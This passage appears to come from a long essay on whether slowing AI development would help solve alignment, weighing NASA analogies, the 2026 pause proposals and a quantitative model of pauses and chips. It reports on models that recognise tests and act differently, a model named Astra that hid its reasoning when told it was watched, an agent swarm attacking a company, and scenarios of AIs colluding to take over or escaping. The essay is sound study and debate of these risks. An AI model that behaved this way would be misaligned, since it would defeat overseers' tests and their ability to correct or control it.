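| Product that doesn't respond to testing | Yes | Models can notice tests and may behave differently |
| Single builder | One programme with a central engineering team | Several competing companies |
| Authority to delay | NASA, Congress, technicians and others | Mostly the companies themselves |
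| No rival | Nobody could cause a disaster by launching first | A less careful developer could |

### Understanding the system and saying what it should do

Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. He doesn't claim to be an expert on reliability, but some of his colleagues built devices that had to work the first time, including a component of NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Such teams start by working out exactly what a device has to do and what heat, vibration and other stresses it will meet. They build models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts, and compare the predictions with simulations and laboratory tests.

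The engineers design the tests to produce many measurements because they would learn much less from a simple pass. Suppose a strut should bend 2 millimetres under a certain load and it bends 3. It hasn't broken, so it passes, but the engineers now know that their model is wrong and that its other predictions may be wrong too. AI developers have no comparable model of alignment. If an AI system refuses 999 of 1,000 dangerous requests, its developers know its score, but they had no theory that predicted it and have none that predicts what a more capable system would score.

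More time would let researchers look for such a theory, but they might not find one. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). A space programme starts with an idea that should work according to established science, and engineers spend years making it work in practice. He imagines somebody asking an aerospace engineer to apply the same process to a contagious virus that reverses ageing. A sensible engineer would refuse, because nobody knows what such a virus would look like, and extra inspections wouldn't help them find out. Webb needed ten new technologies, but its engineers knew what each had to do and which physical laws governed it.

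Yudkowsky thinks scientists understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside a language model. This is debatable, since AI researchers can read every number in a model and rerun it as often as they like, which biologists can't do with a human body. But AI researchers can't yet use this access to make reliable predictions, and nobody knows how many years that would take.

The specification is a harder problem. In 2022, Achiam called for hundreds of pages describing how AI should behave in different applications and how much error is acceptable. Byrnes replied by imagining an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because Bezos and his employees hadn't invented it yet. An AGI would be valuable largely because it could do this kind of work, which no list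 of correct actions could cover.

Byrnes argues against the alternative of specifying only what the AI must not do, such as break the law, because a capable AI that followed the letter of the rules would find loopholes, however long the list. If it followed their spirit, a single rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages of rules.

He probably goes too far, because even a well-meaning assistant needs to know what people want where they disagree, such as on when to give medical advice. One commenter notes that much of the safety work on current chatbots consists of writing such documents, which get longer as models improve. Another recommends a method from industrial safety, in which engineers specify the harmful outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. If lightning could destroy a piece of equipment, they would make sure it was never outside in a thunderstorm,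 without describing everything else it should do. This makes the specification much shorter, but developers would still have to recognise the dangerous conditions in advance, including ones the AI had created.

Byrnes suspects that a useful specification would describe an AI's motives rather than its actions, but he doesn't know how to write one or test whether a system meets it. A few more years would be enough to write a very long rulebook, but that wouldn't solve the main difficulty of specifying motives and testing for them.

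### When the decisive attempt differs from every test

Yudkowsky calls a project "oneshot" if a bad enough failure rules out a second attempt. He uses three historical cases to argue that testing and experience make these projects safer but do not remove the risk of such a failure.

The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio so that engineers could fix unexpected faults. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so engineers could not correct the mistake.

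NASA lost the $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had experience from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could put a probe in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't keep it weightless there for eleven months.

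France began the Maginot Line in 1929, drawing on its experience of the First World War. Its generals expected the Ardennes forest to hold up a German attack for at least three days, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. Germany attacked through the forest in 1940 and France fell. The line did steer the attack away from the fortified border, as intended, so it wasn't simply a blunder. But the French had no chance to correct their plan, because the invasion, though gradual, with one battalion following another, was still much too fast for anyone to build new defences.

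Yudkowsky sees the same problem in AI. People need to know how to survive an AI that could kill everyone, and they have to work it out from experiments on AIs that can't. He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten. The person may be the same in both cases, but a thief would have good reason to return the ten dollars. He says he doesn't want researchers to ignore experiments or prove everything from pure theory, and points out that Mars Observer would have failed sooner if NASA had tested less.

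Extra time would have helped in some of these cases more than in others. Another round of checks on a replica would probably have caught the error in Viking's update before it left Earth. More ground tests might never have revealed the leak in Mars Observer, though a longer series of similar flights could have. France had eleven years, but its commanders disregarded evidence they needed to heed, from war games that suggested Germany could come through the Ardennes.

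Having only one attempt also doesn't determine how likely it is to fail. Carlsmith points out that someone drinking from a bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned, but doesn't worry because poison is so unlikely. Webb also had only one chance, and it worked.

Unlike any of these machines, an AI might recognise when it is being tested. Webb's sunshield could not detect whether it was unfolding in California or in space. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines a space capsule whose software sets a variable to 1 in every test and to 0 when astronauts are on board. The variable affects many other calculations in ways the engineers can't work out from the code. However many tests the capsule passed, they would learn little about how it would behave with astronauts on board. Developers would be in the same position with an AI that could recognise tests and had a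 reason to behave well in them.

Developers can reduce this problem by removing training data that makes a model better at noticing tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.5. But it will be hard to convince a very capable AI that it has a real opportunity to seize power when it doesn't. Extra years would let testers build more convincing fake opportunities, but if capability research continued, models would also get better at spotting them. Testers would gain more from the extra time if model capabilities stayed fixed.

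Even an AI with nothing to hide might change after its tests. The same commenter suggests that thousands of copies running a research programme would meet many more arguments and ideas than they did in testing, and might revise their goals as a result. Longer tests would catch some of these changes, but would be less useful against those that happen only when the AI is in charge.

Carlsmith suggests instead preventing any single AI from ever being in a position to overpower humanity. A misaligned AI would then be more like Hubble, which had a serious fault that astronauts could repair. He thinks this is plausible and worth working towards. But people would probably need other powerful AIs to contain each one, for example to defend computer networks against a superintelligent hacker. These AIs might be able to take over if they coordinated, or even without coordinating if many of them sought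 power at around the same time, perhaps because a war had made everyone more vulnerable.

Yudkowsky replies that an arrangement in which AIs restrain one another also has to work the first time. This is true, but the backups on Webb also had to work the first time, and they were still worth having because they made failure less likely.

### How far lessons from weaker systems carry over

Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that there will be a first critical try, the first attempt at which failure would be fatal, but they disagree with him about how well people can prepare for it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and from failures that harm nobody. They already had small-scale models of alignment failures, and they knew they hadn't yet met their standards for understanding AI systems. They could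 also study deception before any model was good enough at it to be dangerous.

Christiano doubts that developers will ever need to align a weak system and hope that the alignment carries over to a far more intelligent one. With the methods he can foresee, they would keep training the system as it gradually became more capable and could correct problems as they appeared.

Byrnes doesn't think gradual progress solves the problem. If people feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he says, it wouldn't help to test one with a tenth of the yield, then two-tenths, because a safe test wouldn't show that the next would be safe. He also distinguishes reliability from robustness. A car might work 99.99 percent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but hardly at all at high speed in cold rain. In his view, language models can become very reliable at particular tasks while still going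 wrong in strange situations. He notes that years of effort have failed to produce a model that nobody can jailbreak.

The bomb example also supports the other side. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* notes that physicists had worked out before the first nuclear test that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. They could do this without a dangerous experiment because they understood the physics. This is encouraging about what researchers can do when they understand a problem well, but less so about how far they can get without that understanding.

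Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, set out a more precise view in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He thinks each new level of AI capability carries some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, which work on weaker systems can substantially reduce. In his view, this process repeats for a limited number of rounds, until either a catastrophe happens or people can hand the problem over to AIs that will deal with it properly.

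A hypothetical example shows where he and Yudkowsky differ. Suppose there are five such rounds, each with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 percent. If work on weaker systems halves the risk in every round, the total falls to 23 percent. Now suppose the fifth round is so different from the others that it carries a 50 percent risk whatever people have learned. Halving the risk in the first four rounds then lowers the total only from 67 percent to 59 percent. Both versions include critical tries and assume that people learn from experiments, but they differ in how much of that learning still applies in the last round.

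Commenters on both sides agreed that this was the real disagreement and that Yudkowsky's essay didn't settle it. His analogies show that lessons can fail to carry over, but not how often they will. Marks says that the value of preparation depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how similar those systems are to the dangerous ones. A slowdown would directly improve only the amount of time.

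Researchers could gather some evidence on the question now. Before each new model, they could write down how they expect its alignment to differ from the last one's, and then check. A long record of accurate predictions, particularly for models with new designs, would support Marks, while frequent surprises would support Yudkowsky. Even a perfect record would cover only models whose failures people could survive, so Yudkowsky could reasonably say that the most important prediction was still untested.

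### Telling a real solution from a false one

Webb's reviewers could find faults in the programme because aerospace engineers broadly agree about what a sound test looks like. Alignment researchers lack that kind of agreement, which could make a long delay much less valuable.

The most pessimistic answer comes from *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It suggests that people probably wouldn't have much trouble if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong theory if they had three hundred years and no retries. It gives the example of astronomers who agreed for centuries that the sun went round the earth, until Galileo saw moons going round Jupiter.

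But Galileo discovered the mistake with a better instrument, not through a catastrophe. Tools for examining the inside of AI systems might similarly reveal mistakes about alignment, and people could use extra years to build them. Still, the example shows that experts can agree for a long time on something false, so agreement among alignment researchers wouldn't be enough to justify a launch.

Soares thinks organisations would struggle to judge proposed solutions, because officials deciding who may build more powerful AI would hear many incompatible claims. One developer might say that its model almost never says anything offensive, another that its tests show the model can't yet deceive people, and a third that its AIs will report one another for misbehaving. Without a mature science of how AI systems think, officials would have no good way to compare these claims. They would also find it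 hard to keep refusing rich and powerful companies when they couldn't say what was missing.

He thinks regulation could work if the field matured first. He would look for several teams that could write by hand some of the programs AI systems now learn through training, and predict a system's strange failures before anyone had seen them. Officials could then rely on the consensus of people who had shown they understood the subject. Even then, the best theory might fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries, and only small discrepancies, such as one in Mercury's orbit, were signs that it would break down at very high speeds.

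We can see how much this matters with a simple model. Suppose that in each year of a long pause, the field has a 3 percent chance of accepting a correct theory of alignment and a 3 percent chance of accepting a wrong one. Developers build a superintelligence based on whichever theory the field accepts first, and they get no second attempt.

| Length of pause | Correct theory accepted | Wrong theory accepted | Still waiting |
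|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 23% | 23% | 54% |
| 30 years | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 300 years | 50% | 50% | almost 0% |

With the original reviewers, the chance of success never rises above 50 percent, however long the pause lasts. If better reviewers cut the chance of accepting a wrong theory to 1 percent a year, the chance of success reaches 53 percent after 30 years. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out partly correct theories, which might be good enough. But it shows why the ability to reject wrong theories could matter more than extra time to develop correct ones.

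There is reason to be more optimistic than Soares. Christiano argues that in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to invent one. If alignment is similar, reviewers don't need to be as clever as the people or AIs whose work they review. But as Bowkis and colleagues warned about automated research, some alignment work depends on judgements for which nobody has clear criteria. Checking is easy when people know what a correct answer has to do, and in alignment they would still have to learn this.

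Soares raises another difficulty with using the time to build a science of AI. Researchers who understand how a model works will also see how to make it more capable, probably before they see how to align it. Progress during a pause might therefore shorten the time left after it ended, unless somebody could restrict how developers used the new knowledge. He no longer thinks researchers can feasibly finish alignment research before dangerous AI arrives, barring an unusually impressive theoretical breakthrough. He would prefer to stop AI development altogether and look for another route to an advanced future, such as running human minds on computers, although he considers that dangerous too.

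### Who builds it, and who can decide to wait

Webb was a single programme with many contractors, and it had the same project manager from 2011, according to Shapiro. Engineers who needed two more years could make their case within one organisation and to one main funder.

Several companies are trying to build advanced AI, and reviewers at one company may persuade it to wait without slowing the others. More time before superintelligence won't change this by itself, and it could bring in more competitors. Governments could use the time to agree on rules or merge the leading projects.

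A single builder also has disadvantages, because several independent teams are less likely to share the same mistaken theory. Soares wants multiple teams with competing models for this reason. Alignment probably needs to copy only the telescope programme's single decision about when to launch, and many separate research groups could still inform that decision.

AI developers also have weaker reasons than NASA to wait for a complete solution. A telescope that failed to unfold would have been useless, and everyone would have known within weeks. Christiano notes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Customers will pay for a system that does good work today even if its goals would make it dangerous later, so commercial success doesn't show that the problem is solved. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific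 one much less.

Byrnes is harsher about the companies. As far as he can tell, no current or likely future AI company has the ability, culture or time for the kind of engineering he describes, and the companies generally don't want to do it. He and Achiam agree that AI developers should learn from other engineers. Byrnes thinks this advice is mainly a criticism of OpenAI and its competitors, since engineers who followed those practices would have to stop once they no longer understood what they were building.

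A culture of this kind takes years to develop because people have to learn to report near misses, investigate small faults and stop work without fear of punishment. But Webb's managers had decades of aerospace experience and still allowed a schedule that discouraged people from stopping. An AI company that spent ten more years racing its rivals would probably get better at racing without developing this culture.

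### Which obstacles more time would remove

More time would let AI developers do more of the work they already know how to do, such as running long tests of AI agents, repeating one another's results, inviting outside audits and rehearsing what to do when a system misbehaves. They could also list the ways their monitoring might fail and check whether a single mistake would disable several safeguards at once, as the telescope's engineers did with its release devices. Byrnes's critics are right that making individual components very reliable is worthwhile even if it doesn't make the whole system safe. For this work, an extra year is likely to help AI developers about as much as it helped NASA.

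Alignment research lacks theory and a usable specification, its tests differ from real use, models can recognise those tests, and a real solution is hard to identify. These are mainly problems of understanding. Solving them takes time, but people could spend decades on them and fail. Yudkowsky and Marks disagree largely about these problems. If lessons from weaker systems carry over well to stronger ones, developers may manage with much less theory than Webb's engineers had. If they carry over badly, more years of experiments on weaker systems would mostly add unjustified confidence.

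The remaining obstacles are failures of coordination: too many builders, too little authority to delay, and rivals who may not wait. More time would help only if people used it to reach and enforce an agreement. It is more natural to see time as depending on coordination, since developers who could coordinate could take as many years as they needed.

They could also decide not to launch at all, as Congress nearly did with Webb in 2011. An AI programme with the same kind of oversight could spend thirty years on alignment, fail to find a convincing solution and still avoid disaster, as long as somebody had the authority to keep blocking the launch.

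## What a deliberate slowdown could buy

In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, didn't sign it. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. By then, several people had proposed delays of a few months to ten years.

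### Three proposals from 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on alignment. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his uses for the time: more careful operations, alignment research, interpretability, and longer testing.

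Two recent developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research noticeably over the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal more from today's models. This is a good argument against the 2023 letter, but somebody could use it against him too, since next year's models will be even better to study than this year's.

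In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to pace the frontier.

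Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei assumes, without really arguing for it, that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Whether he is right to assume this affects how long a slowdown to ask for. A year or two could be plenty if developers mostly need to apply known methods better, but probably not if they are missing a theory of alignment.

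The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A and is recommending it, not predicting it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal. The two countries regulate frontier AI together, so that each can take time to become confident in its systems without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

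Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, in which people would solve alignment and spread AI's benefits widely. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but he doesn't think the world is on course to have it. He also expects AI to transform the economy during the slowdown, with GDP potentially doubling every year.

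Christiano, in his lectures this autumn, gave a different reason to slow down. He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the odds would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stresses that this is a subjective judgment with no quantitative model behind it. He argues that developers and governments will need to be able to stop at the most dangerous point, and that they don't yet have the security, governance or risk management to do it. He would probably slow down now, until they have them.

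Christiano's slowdown could therefore be worthwhile even if alignment research made little progress, but it would need to produce working institutions, such as shared safety standards and some international coordination. Amodei and the AI Futures Project also want better institutions, but their case depends much more on how quickly researchers can make AI safer in the extra time.

### A model of what a year is worth

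Nobody has measured how quickly safety researchers can make progress. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan calculates how productive their research would have to be for a regulator to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months. The delay is limited because a rival could have caught up by then.

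The scenario comes from Gan's study of how to divide a company's chips. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and the developer uses half of its chips for capability research and 5 percent for safety. Its supply of chips doubles every six months. Better models speed up capability research, so the developer covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in those months.

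Safety researchers remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month when they have 5 percent of the chips, and they learn only 2.74 times as fast when they have all the chips.

Gan divides the hazard into two parts. State hazard comes from running a model, and it builds up for as long as the developer runs it. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how much capability rises rather than how long the rise takes. A developer that advances twice as fast faces twice the step hazard each month, but for half as long. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion.

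Suppose a developer does no safety research and spends twice as long at each level of capability. It runs each model for twice as long, so the total state hazard doubles, but it takes the same steps, so the total step hazard doesn't change. The slowdown therefore makes catastrophe more likely. In Gan's scenario, cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of the chips raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. Slowing development this way is only worthwhile if people learn enough in the meantime.

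In the worked example, the ceiling is a hazard of about 0.049 a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The state hazard of the final model, before any protection, is 2.82 a month. If it stayed that high for a month, the chance of catastrophe would be 94 percent. The minimum time then follows in a few steps:

1. The unprotected hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to cut it 57-fold.
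2. A 57-fold cut takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. With every chip on safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months. The developer therefore needs at least 17.2 months (calculated before rounding).
4. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the original 18 and 12 of delay.
5. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

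A productivity of 0.57 wouldn't be enough, because a developer that used every chip for safety research for all 30 months would never reach the final model. In Gan's solution, the developer puts all its chips into safety research for the first 12 months and leaves capability where it is. It then spends 18 months going through the same levels of capability at the same speed as it would have without the delay.

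Because the chip supply quadruples in a year, the late developer can do this with an eighth of its chips instead of half. In the table, the supply at the original starting date is set to 1.

| Months into the path | Chips, starting on time | Half of them | Chips, starting a year late | One-eighth of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
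| 18 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 4 |

The remaining seven-eighths can go to safety research throughout. This plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. If Gan's assumption is right, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent. At 0.69 times the assumed productivity, the chance under the plan is 8 percent.

Under this plan, customers get no services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. A regulator who could be sure that productivity was at least as high as assumed could choose a plan with a smaller loss. The developer would hold capability constant for only 7.5 months and go on serving customers when development resumed. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of their five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

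### How far to trust these figures

Gan took the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the year of permitted delay from the AI Futures Project. The same group judged that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce the drop. The model therefore can't be evidence that a year of safety research is valuable, because it assumes this. It is more useful for working out what follows if the group's judgment is right, and how wrong that judgment could be before the promises fail.

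Gan also cites much lower estimates of the starting risk. The forecasting group Samotsvety gives a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. Using a lower figure doesn't change the minimum productivity, because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. A slower takeoff, one that takes 36 months at full speed, lowers the minimum only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.50.

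A more important assumption is that what researchers learn from weak models protects fully against strong ones, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Marks disagree about. If half of that knowledge loses its value over the takeoff, learning first works only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumes. Gan also models the rival only as a fixed 12-month limit, and assumes that the developer obeys the rules and that someone can measure the hazard.

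The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, and checked the output himself. The minimum-time calculation is simple enough for readers to check. The 8 percent figure depends on many more assumptions, and I wouldn't rely much on it.

### Pausing early or late

A planner who can delay for one year also has to decide when to do it. Gan calculates the value of a month's pause as the future hazard it removes minus the hazard of running the current model during that month. At the start of the takeoff, the future hazard totals 1.386. A month of safety research at the usual rate removes about 8.6% of that, or 0.119, while running the current model adds only 0.002. The net reduction of about 0.117 lowers the chance of catastrophe by roughly 3 percentage points.

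Later months of a pause are worth less because the current model is more dangerous and there is less hazard still to come. After month 15.9, pausing for another month does more harm than good. Developers can delay that point to month 16.7 by moving the chips from capability research to safety research.

Under Gan's main assumptions, pausing immediately is best. A 12-month pause at the start, with capability researchers' chips going to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Starting later is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge also loses its value. In that case, the best pause starts at month 9.2 and leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

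The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more sympathetic to late pauses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he finds that under many sets of assumptions, it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. During the pause, safety researchers would be working with the systems that matter most.

But late pauses need much better timing. If a regulator in Gan's scenario planned to pause at month 14 but took three months to act, the pause would come too late to help. The regulator would also have to recognise month 14 when it came, just before the period when capability rises fastest. Christiano's argument for slowing down now is strongest here, because a government that can't yet stop development shouldn't count on stopping it at exactly the right moment.

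Bostrom considers how delay would affect people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. If superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases, people who died during a delay would miss the cure.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year would save more of today's people than it would lose if the delay cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start cuts the risk of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, so the delay would easily be worth it if catastrophe meant extinction.

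The case for a pause is less clear if the risk at full speed is 5 percent and safety research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes. The same pause then lowers the risk to about 4.1 percent, which only just justifies the delay. Older people also have more to lose by waiting. An 80-year-old has about a 5 percent chance of dying within a year, so a delay that benefits humanity as a whole could easily be bad for them.

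By the same reasoning, Plan A's ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 7 percentage points. That figure assumes medicine doesn't advance during the delay, but Plan A's supporters expect it to. Rodriguez (2026) argues that today's models could transform science and medicine even if companies built nothing stronger. Anyone who counts future generations would also accept much longer delays, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

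### What companies did with their pauses in 2026

So far, companies have paused for weeks rather than years. OpenAI stopped training its Astra model for a little over two weeks before releasing it, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added new safeguards. Rodriguez reports that it used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

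The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't judge whether Astra was safe. The model detected that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading it. OpenAI released it anyway. The extra time let people find a problem, but nobody had the authority to extend the pause until the company fixed it. However, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September in response to its researchers' concerns.

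Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It will start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to Amodei. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes what the company is doing with the time:

- It is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had already moved.
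- It has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.
- It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make them harder to steal.
- It is improving its training data and its reinforcement learning environments, and checking the safety of major new algorithms before using them.

A hundred people is about a sixth of the technical safety researchers McAleese counted worldwide. If they stay in their new roles, the transfer could matter more than the six-week delay, which is a small fraction of the year or two Amodei hopes for. However, many of the announced measures are for security, which stops outsiders from stealing a model but doesn't align it. Security work is the kind of preparation Christiano wants before a longer slowdown, and it suits a short delay because engineers already know how to do it.

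### Rivals who don't slow down

Companies keep their pauses short largely because their rivals carry on. Amodei considers even six weeks substantial, since only a few months separate the leading American companies. Rodriguez argues that pausing will put a company further behind as AI takes over AI research. If a company pauses for a month today, its competitors gain about a month on it. Once a competitor can run thousands of automated researchers around the clock, it might make as much progress in that month as it would in several months today.

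Companies have adapted their safety rules to competitive pressure. In 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic has dropped its commitments to slow or stop unilaterally, while signing deals for $500 billion of computing power. Supporters of a slowdown mostly accept that companies won't do enough voluntarily, and they want rules that bind every company.

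Domestic rules would not apply to Chinese developers. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project estimates a lead of 4 to 8 months, but thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On either estimate, the United States could probably pause alone for several months without falling behind. A slowdown of one or two years would use up the lead, unless American models kept improving or China slowed too.

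Amodei would try to extend the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by protecting American models from theft and unauthorised copying. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But these measures may make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

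Plan A avoids this problem by restricting both countries together, but it depends on an agreement that neither government has accepted. They have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is a much smaller commitment than delaying superintelligence by ten years. The plan should therefore have a fallback in case either government refuses. Christiano's preparations would be useful with or without a deal, because a country could build much of the necessary security and oversight before reaching one.

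### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Another worry is that companies will keep buying chips during the pause and then use them all at once when it ends. Suppose Gan's developer pauses for 12 months at the start, then goes back to spending half of its chips on capability research. By then it has four times as many chips, so it catches up quickly and finishes the takeoff only 5.2 months late.

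In Gan's model, this catching up can reduce the risk. Even if safety research achieves nothing, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, because the developer spends an extra year running a fairly safe model and then hurries through the period when its models are most dangerous. This result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If developers who move twice as fast make more than twice as many dangerous mistakes per month, hurrying at the end could make the pause harmful. I find this pessimistic assumption more plausible, since people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes.

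The danger from unused chips grows with the length of the pause. The chip supply surely can't keep doubling every six months for the ten years of Plan A, because it would grow a millionfold, but even doubling every two years would make it 32 times as large. The AI Futures Project warns that unused chips could produce a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed.

A regulator could deal with this by controlling how development resumes. Gan's plan of learning first would limit the late developer to an eighth of its chips. Rodriguez describes a slowly rising cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a single model. Such limits become less effective as researchers learn to train good models with fewer chips, which the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did in 2025, so the regulator would have to keep revising them. They would also be useless if the agreement broke down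 and nobody enforced them, so a long pause probably needs a limit on how many chips companies build as well.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

Enforcing a slowdown requires measuring what companies are doing. Lambert argues in *ModelTalk* (Schneider, Lambert and Sun) that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers the idea of pacing it to that of a pause. If he is right, it will be hard to tell whether a company has slowed down, since its most capable model may be unreleased.

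Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company, with the same access as employees. Bank supervisors sometimes work in a similar way. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord recommends similar steps for the industry. But the accord is voluntary, and evaluators can report a violation but not stop it. Mathur notes that Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.

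Rules about chips are probably the easiest to enforce, because inspectors can detect large computing centres and distinguish training a model from running it for customers. A rule that reserved chips for safety research would be harder to enforce, because some work is both safety and capability research, and a company could relabel its capability research as safety.

Rodriguez also considers safety checkpoints, which let a company continue until its model reaches a dangerous capability and then require the company to prove that it can control the model. Checkpoints are attractive because the delay lasts only as long as the problem does. But they work only if the tests are reliable, and Astra could often tell when it was being tested. The dangerous model also exists by the time a company reaches a checkpoint, so somebody could steal it or it could try to escape.

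A ceiling on the hazard, like the one in Gan's model, would be even harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to estimate a probability that nobody knows how to measure. It would also make the length of the slowdown unpredictable. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the simulated developer needs 25 months of delay to stay under the ceiling, and if it is a quarter as productive, the developer needs 52. A rule that fixes how companies divide their chips would make the delay predictable, but the remaining risk would then depend on how productive safety research turns out to be.

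## Other variables that decide whether alignment research succeeds

Extra time helps only if researchers use it to make progress and developers then apply the results. The speed of takeoff matters too, because researchers may learn more from a year spent studying nearly dangerous systems than from a year spent studying weak ones. Some people in the field conclude that it pays too much attention to timelines.

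### Whether a forecast should change what researchers work on

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting on LessWrong as johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, argued that forecasts of AGI should rarely affect what alignment researchers do. He reasoned as follows:

1. At any given time, engineers would need about 18 months to build, test and deploy the best alignment idea available. He thought six months more realistic, but allowed for projects overrunning.
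2. If takeoff is more than 18 months away, researchers should concentrate on improving their basic understanding and finding better ideas.
3. A promising newcomer may need three to five years of study before contributing much. If AGI is more than about five years away, the field should invest heavily in recruitment and mentoring.
4. The right plan is therefore much the same whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away.

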